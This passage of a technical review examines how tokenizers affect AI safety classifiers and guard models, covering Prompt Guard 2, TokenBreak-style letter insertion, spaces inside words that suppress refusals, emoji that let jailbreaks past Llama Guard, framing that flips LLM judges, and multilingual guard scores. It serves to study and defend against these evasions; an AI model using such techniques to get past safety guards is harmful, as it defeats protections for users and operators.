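| freelot tery | freelottery |

All three versions give the network the same tokens, so they must get the same label, whatever the network learned in training. For text that fits into the guard's window of 512 tokens, adding or removing ordinary spaces therefore has an evasion rate of zero, which training on spaced-out examples couldn't guarantee. This applies only to spaces and doesn't help the guard recognise a misspelled or reworded attack.

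The change also lets more spaced-out text fit in the 512-token window. If every letter takes up a token, the window holds only about a hundred English words. Once the spaces are removed, spaced-out text takes no more tokens than ordinary text. Meta reports the same latency for both 86-million-parameter versions, 92.4 milliseconds for 512 tokens, so the change doesn't seem to have slowed the guard.

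The drawback is that English becomes, for this guard, an unsegmented script like Thai or Chinese. The tokenizer discards the spaces between words and has to infer where each word begins and ends, which can't always be recovered from the letters. For example, "he is now here" and "he is nowhere" both become "heisnowhere", so the guard has to give them the same label even though they mean nearly opposite things. Such pairs are uncommon, and few would matter for detecting jailbreaks.

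Misplaced boundaries are likely to matter more. Chester's later audit found that the tokenizer could produce them and that the guard could then label an attack harmless.

Removing the markers that show where words begin may also reduce accuracy on ordinary text. The original mDeBERTa was trained on English with spaces, and its vocabulary has separate entries for many word pieces depending on whether they begin a word. Fine-tuning had to adapt the network to English without those markers. Meta's overall results improved, so any loss must have been smaller than the gains from the other changes, but the published figures don't separate the two.

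### Meta's results for English

Meta compared the versions on a private benchmark of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, built from datasets it had not used in training.

| Model | AUC | Attacks detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. (Chennabasappa and colleagues print 0.98 for the larger new model, which is probably a misprint, since that would put it below the old one.)

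The first version's high AUC is consistent with its low detection rate, because a small group of harmless prompts with very high scores can ruin detection at a strict threshold while barely lowering the AUC. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks. If 13 of the harmless prompts score higher than every attack and the other 987 score lower than every attack, the AUC is 0.987. But an operator who accepts only ten false alarms must set the threshold above some of those 13, and therefore above every attack, so the guard detects no attacks.

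Prompt Guard 1 probably had a milder form of this problem. In Meta's 2024 tests, it detected 97.5% of unfamiliar English jailbreaks but flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts, which is consistent with this, though the tests used different data. Meta credits the new loss function for the improvement in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the example shows why fewer false alarms on unfamiliar text would raise detection so much.

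These results are good evidence that the second version is better at its narrower task, though outsiders can't check the private benchmark. They don't show how well it handles spaced-out text. Meta published no separate score for disguised prompts, so there is no evasion rate to compare with the 99.8% from 2024. The tokenizer's rules show that spaces alone can no longer change the label, but finding out whether other disguises can would require a test. Meta lists adaptive attacks among the guard's remaining weaknesses.

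Chennabasappa and colleagues designed the benchmark to test for jailbreak techniques, regardless of whether the content was harmful, so the figures also don't measure how well the guard detects harmful requests. Blocking dangerous questions in plain English requires a different guard.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data the agents use. Using recorded runs of ten language models, they found that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without a guard and 7.5% with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. The share of tasks the agents completed barely fell, from 47.7% to 47.0%.

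This is more useful to an operator than a detection rate, but the attacks were all of one type. The runs were also recordings, so no attacker could respond to the guard. Chennabasappa and colleagues say that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

The fix also helps only those who install it. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to switch to the new version, which can directly replace the old one. The page for the first version still lists almost 900,000 downloads in a month. Automated systems may account for many of these, but some services are probably still running the model that failed the 2024 audit.

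## The same words under three tokenizers

Prompt Guard 2 deletes the spaces, then splits the text using the Unigram method. Many other classifiers use BPE (byte-pair encoding) or WordPiece, and one extra letter can make the three methods split the same word in different places.

### One stray letter

Suppose someone types "slottery", with a stray *s* in front of "lottery".

A BPE tokenizer starts its training with single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, merges them into a new symbol, and repeats this until its vocabulary reaches a set size. To tokenize new text, it splits each word into characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them. The tokenizer in this invented example has learned seven merges.

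| Merge | "lottery" | "slottery" |
|---|---|---|
| l + o | lo t t e r y | s lo t t e r y |
| e + r | lo t t er y | s lo t t er y |
| lo + t | lot t er y | s lot t er y |
| s + lot | no change | slot t er y |
| t + er | lot ter y | slot ter y |
| ter + y | lot tery | slot tery |
| lot + tery | lottery | no change |

In "slottery", the tokenizer merges *s* with "lot" before it can merge "lot" with "tery". The classifier therefore receives "slot" and "tery" instead of the token "lottery".

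WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but at each step it picks the merge that most raises the probability of the training text. To split a new word, it takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what remains, instead of replaying the merges. For "slottery", the longest match is "slot", so the result is again "slot" and "tery".

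Unigram training goes in the opposite direction, starting with a very large vocabulary and repeatedly removing the pieces that matter least to the probability of the training text. Each remaining piece has a probability. To split a new word, the tokenizer multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible division and picks the division with the highest product. Here are three divisions of "slottery", with invented probabilities.

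| Division | Probabilities of the pieces | Product |
|---|---|---|
| s + lottery | 1/100 × 1/10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| slot + tery | 1/10,000 × 1/50,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| s + lot + tery | 1/100 × 1/2,000 × 1/50,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

The first division is 500 times as probable as the second, so the classifier still receives "lottery".

This only works if the vocabulary contains "lottery" as a piece that can occur inside a word. That entry is separate from the "lottery" that begins a word, and a rarer word may not have both. Without the word-internal entry, the best division in the table is "slot" and "tery", the same as for BPE and WordPiece. Unigram also has no advantage when the stray letter is in the middle, because no division of "lotxtery" contains "lottery".

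BPE creates pieces like "tery" while building "lottery" but then rarely uses them alone, so a model gets little training on them. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly" typed with an extra *s*, which leaves the rare token "sembly". It proposes removing such leftovers from the vocabulary and reports that doing so barely changed how well two language models predicted text.

### Nine classifiers

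In *TokenBreak* (2025), Schulz, Yeung and Evans of the security company HiddenLayer tested how much the choice of tokenizer matters to an attacker. They took nine publicly available classifiers, three each for prompt injection, spam and toxic comments, so that each task had one classifier with each kind of tokenizer. They used 1,000 samples for each task. When a classifier detected a sample, they disguised it by adding a single letter to the front of some words.

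| Task | Tokenizer | Detected before | Evasion rate | Still detected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | BPE | 62.2% | 2.09% | 609 |
| Prompt injection | WordPiece | 58.8% | 11.90% | 518 |
| Prompt injection | Unigram | 35.6% | 0% | 356 |
| Spam | BPE | 98.1% | 4.28% | 939 |
| Spam | WordPiece | 99.2% | 78.93% | 209 |
| Spam | Unigram | 99.8% | 0% | 998 |
| Toxicity | BPE | 78.4% | 25.26% | 586 |
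| Toxicity | WordPiece | 78.5% | 76.05% | 188 |
| Toxicity | Unigram | 87.7% | 0% | 877 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For spam and toxicity, the Unigram classifier was the best of the three before the attack and by far the best after it. For prompt injection, it was the worst both before and after. It still detected every sample it had caught before the attack, but that was only 35.6% of the samples, and the other two classifiers caught more even under attack. Choosing an injection detector by evasion rate alone would therefore have meant choosing the least effective of the three.

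Some of those misses may not have been mistakes. The injection samples were prompts that players sent to Mosscap, a game about attacking a language model, and some of them may have been harmless. Schulz and colleagues give no false positive rates for any of the nine classifiers, so we can't tell whether the other two detectors were better or just more likely to flag any prompt.

The evidence that a language model can still follow the altered text is thin. Schulz and colleagues describe giving two prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. It answered the original and altered versions of each in much the same way, so it evidently understood them. But in both versions it refused one request and misunderstood the purpose of the other, so neither prompt achieved its aim even without the disguise.

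### Tokenizer or training?

Schulz and colleagues conclude that a classifier's model family is enough to tell whether it is vulnerable, because the family determines the tokenizer. All three BPE classifiers were RoBERTa models, the WordPiece ones were BERT or DistilBERT, and the Unigram ones were DeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa. This also makes the experiment hard to interpret, because the families differ in architecture and pretraining text as well. The nine classifiers were presumably fine-tuned on different examples, and at least one of the WordPiece classifiers converted everything to lower case, while the other two classifiers for the same task didn't.

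The results suggest that evasion depends on more than the tokenizer. The three RoBERTa classifiers, which use BPE, had evasion rates between 2.09% and 25.26%, and the three WordPiece classifiers had rates between 11.90% and 78.93%. But the BPE classifier for toxicity was easier to evade than the WordPiece classifier for injections. This may be because a comment is often toxic because of one or two words, while an injection tends to be a whole instruction, so more of it is still recognisable after some words are broken.

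A better test would be to train the same model several times and change only the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 language models of about a billion parameters, though it tested question answering, not safety. It used questions that nearly all the models could answer and measured the relative drop in accuracy when the text contained typos, missing spaces, lookalike letters and similar noise. For example, a drop of 0.12 would lower a model's accuracy from 80% to about 70%.

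On noisy English, the drop was 0.12 for the model with XGLM's Unigram tokenizer, 0.18 for the one with WordPiece, and between 0.11 and 0.19 for those with BPE. (Gemma 2, whose developers call its tokenizer Unigram but whose published files specify BPE, had a drop of 0.16.) Unigram did fairly well, but one of the BPE tokenizers did just as well. None of these differences is close to the gap between 0% and 78.93%.

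The two studies are consistent with each other. Altıntaş and colleagues used the kinds of errors people make by accident. Schulz and colleagues added letters to the front of words, which is the change Unigram handles best, and tailored those letters to each classifier. The 14 tokenizers also differ in ways other than their method. For example, XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC normalisation, which explains why its model lost only 0.11 on text in decorative Unicode letters, compared with an average loss of 0.53.

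*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) separates these factors more strictly by comparing 25 pairs of tokenizers, with a single difference within each pair. The largest effect came from training the tokenizer only on English, which made the models worse at predicting text across 31 languages. Nobody seems to have used this design to measure evasion yet, but it would be the obvious way to settle the question.

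There is good evidence that tokenizers matter in general. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that random character changes disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropped words did at the same rate of corruption. Nine models for comparing sentences all got worse at nearly the same rate when words were dropped, but at widely different rates when characters were changed. With character changes, the rates were more similar among models that shared a tokenizer than among models that didn't.

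A zero evasion rate for one kind of change is a narrow result. Chester's audit had already found other changes that led Prompt Guard 2's Unigram tokenizer to misplace boundaries. Schulz and colleagues reply that language models often can't fully understand text altered in that way. That may be true of the model receiving the text, but the classifier still misclassified it.

### Cutting the text twice

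Replacing a classifier's tokenizer normally means retraining the classifier. Schulz and colleagues propose a defence that avoids retraining. A Unigram tokenizer splits the text first, and a program then looks up each piece in the classifier's own vocabulary. If a piece isn't there, the classifier's tokenizer splits it further. In the earlier example, Unigram splits "slottery" into "s" and "lottery", and a WordPiece classifier then receives "lottery" as a token in its vocabulary.

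| Task | BPE, before and after | WordPiece, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.09% → 0% | 11.90% → 0.17% |
| Spam | 4.28% → 4.08% | 78.93% → 29.74% |
| Toxicity | 25.26% → 18.88% | 76.05% → 22.93% |

The mean evasion rate over these six classifiers fell from 33.09% to 12.63%. This drop is also the study's best evidence that the tokenizer is part of the cause, because the classifiers stayed the same and only the tokenization changed. The WordPiece classifiers improved far more than the BPE ones, and the BPE spam filter hardly improved at all. The way each tokenizer marks word boundaries may partly explain the difference. WordPiece marks the pieces that continue a word, so a "lottery" recovered from "slottery" can match the ordinary entry for the whole word. BPE marks the pieces that begin a word, so the recovered "lottery" lacks the marker and doesn't match the ordinary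 entry.

A 22.93% evasion rate is still high, and the defence could make the classifier perform worse on ordinary text. The Unigram tokenizer splits some normal words differently from the classifier's own tokenizer, so the classifier would receive unfamiliar pieces in harmless messages too. In one of the paper's examples, BPE splits "Revoked" into "Rev" and "oked", while Unigram splits it into "R" and "evoked". The paper doesn't report how these differences affect accuracy or false positives. The defence is probably safest as a temporary measure for a WordPiece classifier that an operator can't replace soon.

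### Broken words in larger models

In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) examined how broken words affect a language model's own refusals, using five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For the first word of the answer, they took the model's highest score for a word that starts a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtracted its highest score for a word that starts a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A positive difference means the model is about to refuse.

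On harmful requests, the difference was between 1.6 and 2.6 in three models before instruction and safety training, and between 9.0 and 15.7 afterwards, so most of the tendency to refuse comes from that training. Inserting spaces inside words where they had the most effect made the difference negative for 80% to 100% of the requests that the five models would otherwise have refused.

This is less serious than it sounds, because in a check of 167 such cases, 18% of the answers were harmful, 30% were partly harmful and 52% were not harmful. A model can start with "Sure" and then say nothing useful, or it may have misread the request.

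Li and colleagues attribute the weakness to a gap in the training data. They searched 30,000 examples from three public collections used for safety training and found no deliberately fragmented text. Their search program could miss lightly fragmented text, since it caught every test prompt with ten or more inserted spaces but only 30% of those with three. The companies' training data may also differ from the public collections. Still, if fragmented text were common in safety training, the search should have found some.

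The models had evidently learned elsewhere to read some fragmented words. When asked to identify 20 of them, the models recovered between 30% (Gemma-3-4B) and 60% (Qwen-2.5-7B). An attacker could exploit a model that reads fragmented words about half the time but has never learned to refuse requests written that way.

Two further tests support this explanation. In all six models tested, changing the words that made a request harmful got past refusals more often than changing neutral words, when refusals were identified by their wording. When another language model judged the answers, this difference appeared in only four of the six. On one model, Unicode characters that changed the token sequence without splitting the important words had less than half the effect of spaces that split them.

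Training on the missing examples worked badly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful prompts, half of which were disguised. The success rate of attacks on Gemma-3-4B fell from 14.0% to 1.5%, but the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 66.8%. On Mistral-7B, attack success fell only from 35.0% to 30.5%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 11.2% to 30.4%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers avoided the extra refusals but didn't reliably stop the attacks. Both methods were tested at a small scale and changed only a limited part of each model, so fuller training might do better.

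Two other remedies looked more promising. Converting the text to a standard form restored between 60% and 100% of refusals when the disguise used substituted characters or odd capitals, but it restored none in four of the five models when the disguise put spaces inside words. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before it answered cut the attack success rate from 5.5% to 1.5%, perhaps because the model first wrote out the broken words in their normal form.

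Screening inputs with a separate guard model, Llama Guard 3, helped most. It cut the attack success rate from 37.0% to 10.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.0% to 7.0% on Mistral-7B, while false refusals rose by only 0.8 percentage points on each. The guard flagged about 95% of the disguised inputs, so breaking up words doesn't evade every guard.

### A detector that reads probabilities

Llama Guard did far worse in the tests in *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own detector prompts a language model to grade how malicious a request is. It averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than using a written grade. It does the same with a second question about how harmless the request is, reverses that score, and averages the two.

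Suppose the model rates maliciousness from 0 to 9, giving a rating of 9 a probability of 0.6 and a rating of 7 a probability of 0.4. The weighted average is 8.2. If the average for harmlessness is 2, the reversed score is 9 − 2 = 7, and the final score is the mean of 8.2 and 7, which is 7.6. The detector blocks the request because 7.6 is above the midpoint of 4.5. The main tests used a scale from 0 to 100. A small change in the probabilities shifts such a score slightly, but it can flip a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

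Zhang and colleagues tested how token segmentation affects guards by inserting emoji into six kinds of jailbreak prompts, which splits words into unusual tokens. The table gives the average share of prompts that each guard let through.

| Guard | Without emoji | With emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 90.48% |
| SelfDefend | 43.69% | 43.06% |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 2.18% |

Llama Guard missed most of these prompts before anyone added emoji, so the 90.48% is not an evasion rate. The prompts included requests in Bengali and requests spread over several turns, and the guard let through more than 95% of those without any disguise. Li and colleagues disguised plain harmful requests instead, which probably explains most of the difference between the two results. But emoji made a large difference where the guard had been working. On one set of automatically generated jailbreaks, they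 raised the share it let through from 47% to 95%.

SelfGrader was clearly the most reliable of the three, but its average hides changes in both directions. The share of handwritten jailbreaks it let through rose from 1.3% to 9.1%, while the share of Bengali prompts it let through fell from 11.75% to zero. SelfDefend, which has a language model write its verdict in words, was about as stable on average, so the test doesn't show that reading probabilities is what protects a guard from broken tokens.

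SelfGrader's strength may depend more on the model that does the grading. By default this is the protected language model, so the guard has the same tokenizer and the same ability to read odd text. SelfGrader also relies heavily on the graded examples in its instructions. Without them, it let through 70.27% of the undisguised prompts. With Vicuna-13B, an older model, it let through 18.50% even with the examples. With Llama-3-8B, its false positive rate averaged 1.9% across four sets of harmless prompts and was 6.3% on the set designed to look harmful.

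### Language models as judges

Many of these results depend on another language model to classify each answer as a successful or failed attack. Li and colleagues compared three such models and found that the measured success rate could differ by up to 18 percentage points. The training methods ranked in the same order under all three, so comparisons within that study are more reliable than the absolute figures.

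Judges can also change their verdict when the harmful content stays the same. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, gave eight judges 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, then added a fixed sentence or short passage before or after each one. The text of the replies didn't change, so broken words can't explain the errors. They also ran most of the judges on the original replies three times to measure how often their verdicts changed between runs.

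Most judges' verdicts barely changed. GPT-4o-mini was the main exception. Placing a short refusal before a harmful reply changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts to "safe", although its repeated judgments differed on only 0.5% of the original replies. Adding an opening sentence that claimed an educational purpose made Llama Guard 4 pass 12.3% of the harmful replies it had previously caught. No addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard from OpenAI, which is less than the 1.5% that differed between repeated judgments of the same text.

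Asking the same judge again doesn't help much. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduced GPT-4o-mini's 19.9% only to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 4 repeated nearly all its errors every time. Better instructions helped far more, and the 19.9% fell to 1.7% when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content. Anyone who runs such tests can easily make this change, but two studies with the same judge can also get different results because they worded the instructions differently.

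*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) had already found that changes in style could raise a judge's false negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewriting the safety policy also switched verdicts between pass and fail, on 2.9% to 7.4% of items depending on the judge. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Different judges' verdicts rarely changed on the same items, so combining several judges should cancel out some of these errors.

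## Whether writing without spaces weakens a safety classifier

In English, spaces usually mark where a word begins and ends, even if the word contains a stray letter. Chinese, Japanese and Thai have no spaces between words, so a tokenizer has to infer every boundary. Many guard models score lower in Chinese than in English. The missing spaces are an obvious possible cause, but there are at least two others.

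### Three explanations

The guard may overlook a harmful word because ambiguous boundaries sometimes lead it to group the characters into the wrong words. It could also be weaker because its developers trained it on less text in that language, or on poor translations. A mismatch in safety policy is another possible cause. Developers usually define "unsafe" with their own country in mind, so a test from another country can count as harmful something the guard was never meant to flag. For example, insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a Thai test set might include jokes about him that an American guard correctly allows under its own rules.

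All three can be true at once, but they predict different results in other languages.

| Cause | Chinese, Japanese, Thai (no spaces) | Korean, Vietnamese, Arabic (spaces) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous boundaries | Weaker in all three | About as good as English |
| Training data | Weaker where data is scarce, so Thai before Chinese | Weaker where data is scarce, so often Vietnamese |
| Safety policy | Weaker only on topics where countries disagree | Weaker only on topics where countries disagree |

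Even in languages written with spaces, the spaces don't always match word boundaries. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, not words, so "Việt Nam" is one word with a space in it. Korean attaches particles to the end of a word, and Arabic attaches "and" and "the" to the beginning. Ambiguous boundaries could therefore cause some trouble in these languages too, but classifiers should still do worst on Chinese, Japanese and Thai if everything else is equal.

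### Finding the words in Chinese

A well-known example of the ambiguity is 南京市长江大桥. It means "Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge" when divided as 南京市 + 长江 + 大桥 (Nanjing City, Yangtze River, big bridge), but "Nanjing's mayor, Jiang Daqiao" when divided as 南京 + 市长 + 江大桥. The fourth character, 长, belongs to "Yangtze" in one reading and to "mayor" in the other. Chinese readers think of the bridge at once because it is famous, but a program needs some other way to decide.

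A filter can avoid deciding where words begin and end. Dong, Cao and colleagues (2006) built a Bayesian spam filter for Chinese email that used n-grams, or runs of neighbouring characters, so that wrong word boundaries couldn't affect it. With overlapping pairs, the example becomes 南京, 京市, 市长 (mayor), 长江 (Yangtze), 江大 and 大桥, so the filter keeps the evidence for both readings. Two of the pairs, 京市 and 江大, mean nothing here, but they do little harm if they are about equally common in spam and good mail.

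Subword tokenizers choose one way to divide a string such as 南京市长江大桥, which can mean "Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge" or "Nanjing mayor Jiang Daqiao". Suppose a Unigram tokenizer's vocabulary gives 南京市 a probability of 1/5,000 and 长江 and 大桥 1/10,000 each. The product for the bridge reading is 1 in 500 billion. The mayor's name is too rare to have its own token, so that reading needs four tokens, 南京, 市长, 江 and 大桥. If their probabilities are 1/4,000, 1/5,000, 1/2,000 and 1/10,000, the product is 1 in 400 trillion. The tokenizer picks the bridge reading because its product is higher.

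The tokenizer would make the same choice in an article about a mayor called Jiang Daqiao, because its probabilities are fixed and don't depend on the topic. The network behind it would then receive tokens for "Yangtze" and "bridge". It may still work out the right meaning from the rest of the article, but only if its training contained enough cases like this. BPE has a similar problem. Many BPE tokenizers first cut text at spaces and punctuation, which leaves a whole Chinese clause as one long "word", and a merge can then join the end of one real word to the start of the next.

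A character-level model always receives the same seven characters and learns from context which of them belong together. Google's multilingual BERT does this for Chinese, because its tokenizer puts a space on each side of every Chinese character before it applies WordPiece. The tokenizer doesn't do this for Thai letters, so one model can treat two scripts that are written without spaces differently.

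Rare characters cause a separate problem. Chinese has tens of thousands of characters, more than most vocabularies can hold. Some tokenizers have a token for each common character and break any other into its UTF-8 bytes, usually three. Others start from bytes and merge them, so a common character becomes one token and a rare one may stay in two or three pieces. The common character 龙 (dragon) probably has its own token, but the rare character 龘, which depicts dragons in flight, may reach the network as the bytes E9, BE and 98. Many other characters contain these bytes, so they mean little separately, and the network has had few chances to learn what they mean together.

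Missing spaces don't cause a tokenizer to break characters into bytes. Thai is written without spaces between words, but it has fewer than 90 letters and signs, which fit easily into any vocabulary. Korean uses spaces but has 11,172 possible syllable blocks, so a rare one can end up as bytes.

### The same spam filters on English and Chinese mail

The 2006 TREC spam track was an early test of whether filters designed mostly for English could handle Chinese. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* reports results for 37,822 English messages and 64,620 Chinese ones. Participating groups received these messages only after submitting their filters, so they couldn't adjust the filters to the Chinese mail.

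The table gives 100% minus each filter's AUC, so lower is better. Each group could enter up to four filters, and the table shows the first from each.

| Group | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelis Assis | 0.0540 | 0.0035 |
| Tufts University | 0.0602 | 0.0023 |
| Jozef Stefan Institute | 0.0605 | 0.0083 |
| CRM114 | 0.1135 | 0.0218 |
| Humboldt University and Strato | 0.1310 | 0.0238 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 0.2884 | 0.2054 |
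| Tony Meyer | 0.4103 | 0.0473 |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 1.3690 | 2.2829 |
| Dalhousie University | 3.1383 | 0.2739 |

Of the 30 filters with results for both languages, 24 did better on the Chinese mail when they received the correct label after every message, and 23 did when the labels arrived later. So the lack of spaces didn't stop ordinary spam filters from working.

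The good mail in the Chinese collection came from a mailing list and the spam from a spam trap (an address set up to attract it), so the two probably differed in many ways besides being wanted or unwanted. The results therefore don't show that Chinese spam is easier to detect. Cormack's trial run had already shown that the collection was easy, but he kept it because it might reveal a Western bias in the filters. It revealed no such bias in most of them.

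Of the six filters that did worse on Chinese, four came from Beijing. Yang, Xu and colleagues explain in *BUPT at TREC 2006* that their filter first divided Chinese text into words. The contest allowed about two seconds per message, so they used a very simple segmenter that had information about characters but not words. They warn that a simplified model performs much worse than a full one. The Tufts filter looked for approximately matching strings instead of words, and *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching* reports "near-perfect performance" on the Chinese mail. Compression-based filters don't need word boundaries either.

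Bad word boundaries seem to have done more harm than having no boundaries. This is only a guess, because the Beijing filters were also among the weaker ones on English, and Yang and colleagues did not run the same filter without the segmenter. The other two filters that did worse were from Harbin.

### Guard models by language

Comparing guards on the same prompts in two languages is more informative than comparing two unrelated collections of email. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) allows this comparison on two English test sets, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, which the team translated into Chinese. The table gives F1 scores on prompts. NemoGuard is from Nvidia, ShieldGemma is from Google, and WildGuard is an open guard trained mainly on English.

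| Guard | ToxicChat, English | ToxicChat, Chinese | WildGuardTest, English | WildGuardTest, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 75.6 | 51.0 | 81.6 | 60.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53.8 | 46.6 | 76.4 | 70.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 70.8 | 65.6 | 88.9 | 82.0 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 69.4 | 62.8 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 71.5 | 69.7 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68.9 | 68.0 | 88.9 | 88.0 |

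All six guards received Chinese text without spaces, yet PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard lost less than 2 points while the other four lost between 5 and 25. Both stable guards had a lot of Chinese safety training. Chinese made up 26.6% of Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training examples, more than English at 21.9%. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes using language models to translate a large English training collection so that the guard covers 17 languages.

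This is good evidence that training matters, but it doesn't entirely rule out an effect from the tokenizer. The PolyGuard version in the table is built on a Qwen model, so the two stable guards probably divide Chinese text in much the same way, and Qwen's developers may have designed their tokenizer with Chinese in mind. The guards' shared base model was also trained on a lot of ordinary Chinese text before any safety training.

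More languages help. The Qwen Team reports these F1 scores on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic and harmless prompts that people translated or adapted for each language.

| Guard | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 49.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 17.3 | 41.5 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 53.4 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 34.9 |
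| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 92.1 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 86.2 | 88.4 | 75.3 |

Missing spaces do not appear to be the main problem, since safety classifiers don't score lowest in Chinese and Japanese, which are written without them. WildGuard scored 80.6 in Chinese, 80.3 in Spanish and only 17.3 in Arabic. Indonesian has spaces and uses the Latin alphabet, but it had the lowest score of the ten languages listed for both PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard. Counting only the largest Qwen3Guard, seven of the eight guards compared have a higher average score for Chinese and Japanese than for Korean and Arabic, which use spaces. The exception is Llama Guard 4, where the two averages are less than a point apart.

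The amount of safety training in each language doesn't fully explain the scores either. Qwen3Guard was trained on about twice as many Korean examples as Japanese ones (9.9% against 4.8%) but scored 5 points lower in Korean. It also had slightly more Indonesian examples than Japanese ones, but scored 16 points lower in Indonesian. These shares exclude the base model's earlier training text, which may matter more. People also adapted the test prompts separately for each language, so some sets may be harder.

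Qwen3Guard's scores are much closer together on PolyGuard's test of model answers, ranging from 76.6 in Chinese to 78.4 in English, with Japanese, Korean and Arabic in between. Llama Guard 3 scored 69.7 in English and between 62.6 and 65.8 in the other four languages. Its lowest score was in Arabic, just below its 62.8 in Chinese.

Thai should be an especially useful test case, because it is written without spaces between words and has far less training text than Chinese. Meta lists it among the languages that Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard cover. But the Qwen Team's tables don't report Thai or Vietnamese separately, and Meta published only a combined result for Prompt Guard's multilingual test, which doesn't show how well the guard does in Thai. Spaces evidently don't guarantee detection, since Bengali has them and Prompt Guard still let through every Bengali prompt in the comparison by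 Wang and colleagues.

Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, tested five guards in 18 languages, and all of them did much better in some languages than in others. She lists seven harmful questions that IBM's smaller Granite Guardian detected in English but labelled safe in at least one of the other nine languages of MultiJail. The guard missed four of the seven in each of Korean, Vietnamese, Swahili and Javanese, three each in Thai and Bengali, two in Italian, and none in Chinese or Arabic. Vajjala chose these questions as examples, so the counts are not error rates, but they fit the boundary explanation very badly.

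Tests of language models' own refusals have also found the worst results in languages both with and without spaces. In *All Languages Matter* (2023), the languages other than English in which models' responses were least safe were Bengali and Hindi, which have spaces, and Japanese, which doesn't. The paper attributes this to the small amount of text in these languages in the models' training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which translating unsafe prompts into languages with little training text raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The share was much lower for languages with more training text.

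### Translated tests and different policies

Many of these scores come from translated tests, and translation can bias them in either direction. A bad translation may turn a harmful prompt into a harmless or meaningless one, so a guard that correctly labels it safe is marked wrong. A smooth translation can make the test too easy, because it keeps the topics and phrasing of the English original and leaves out the slang people use.

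The second problem may favour Qwen3Guard. The Qwen Team translated the Chinese test sets with its own translation system and used the same system to translate training examples into 15 other languages. PolyGuard's training examples and WildGuardTest also come from the same English project. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, multilingual guards generally rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. Raters gave PolyGuard's translations an average score of 81.15, described as high in the paper, but some could still be bad.

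In Vajjala's tests, average scores across languages were highest on Aya Red-teaming, the only one of her four collections that people wrote separately in each language. This suggests that translated prompts don't always make a test easier. But Aya also differs from the other three in its languages and kinds of harm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

Some labels are doubtful in every language. MultiJail counts "Who are the people getting married?" as harmful, so a guard that reasonably passes it is marked wrong. Three of Vajjala's four collections contain only prompts labeled harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. When she tested the two Granite Guardian models on RTP-LX, which also includes safe prompts, both flagged too many of the safe ones. The difference between their accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts was much larger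 in Swahili, Thai and Hindi, of which only Thai is written without spaces.

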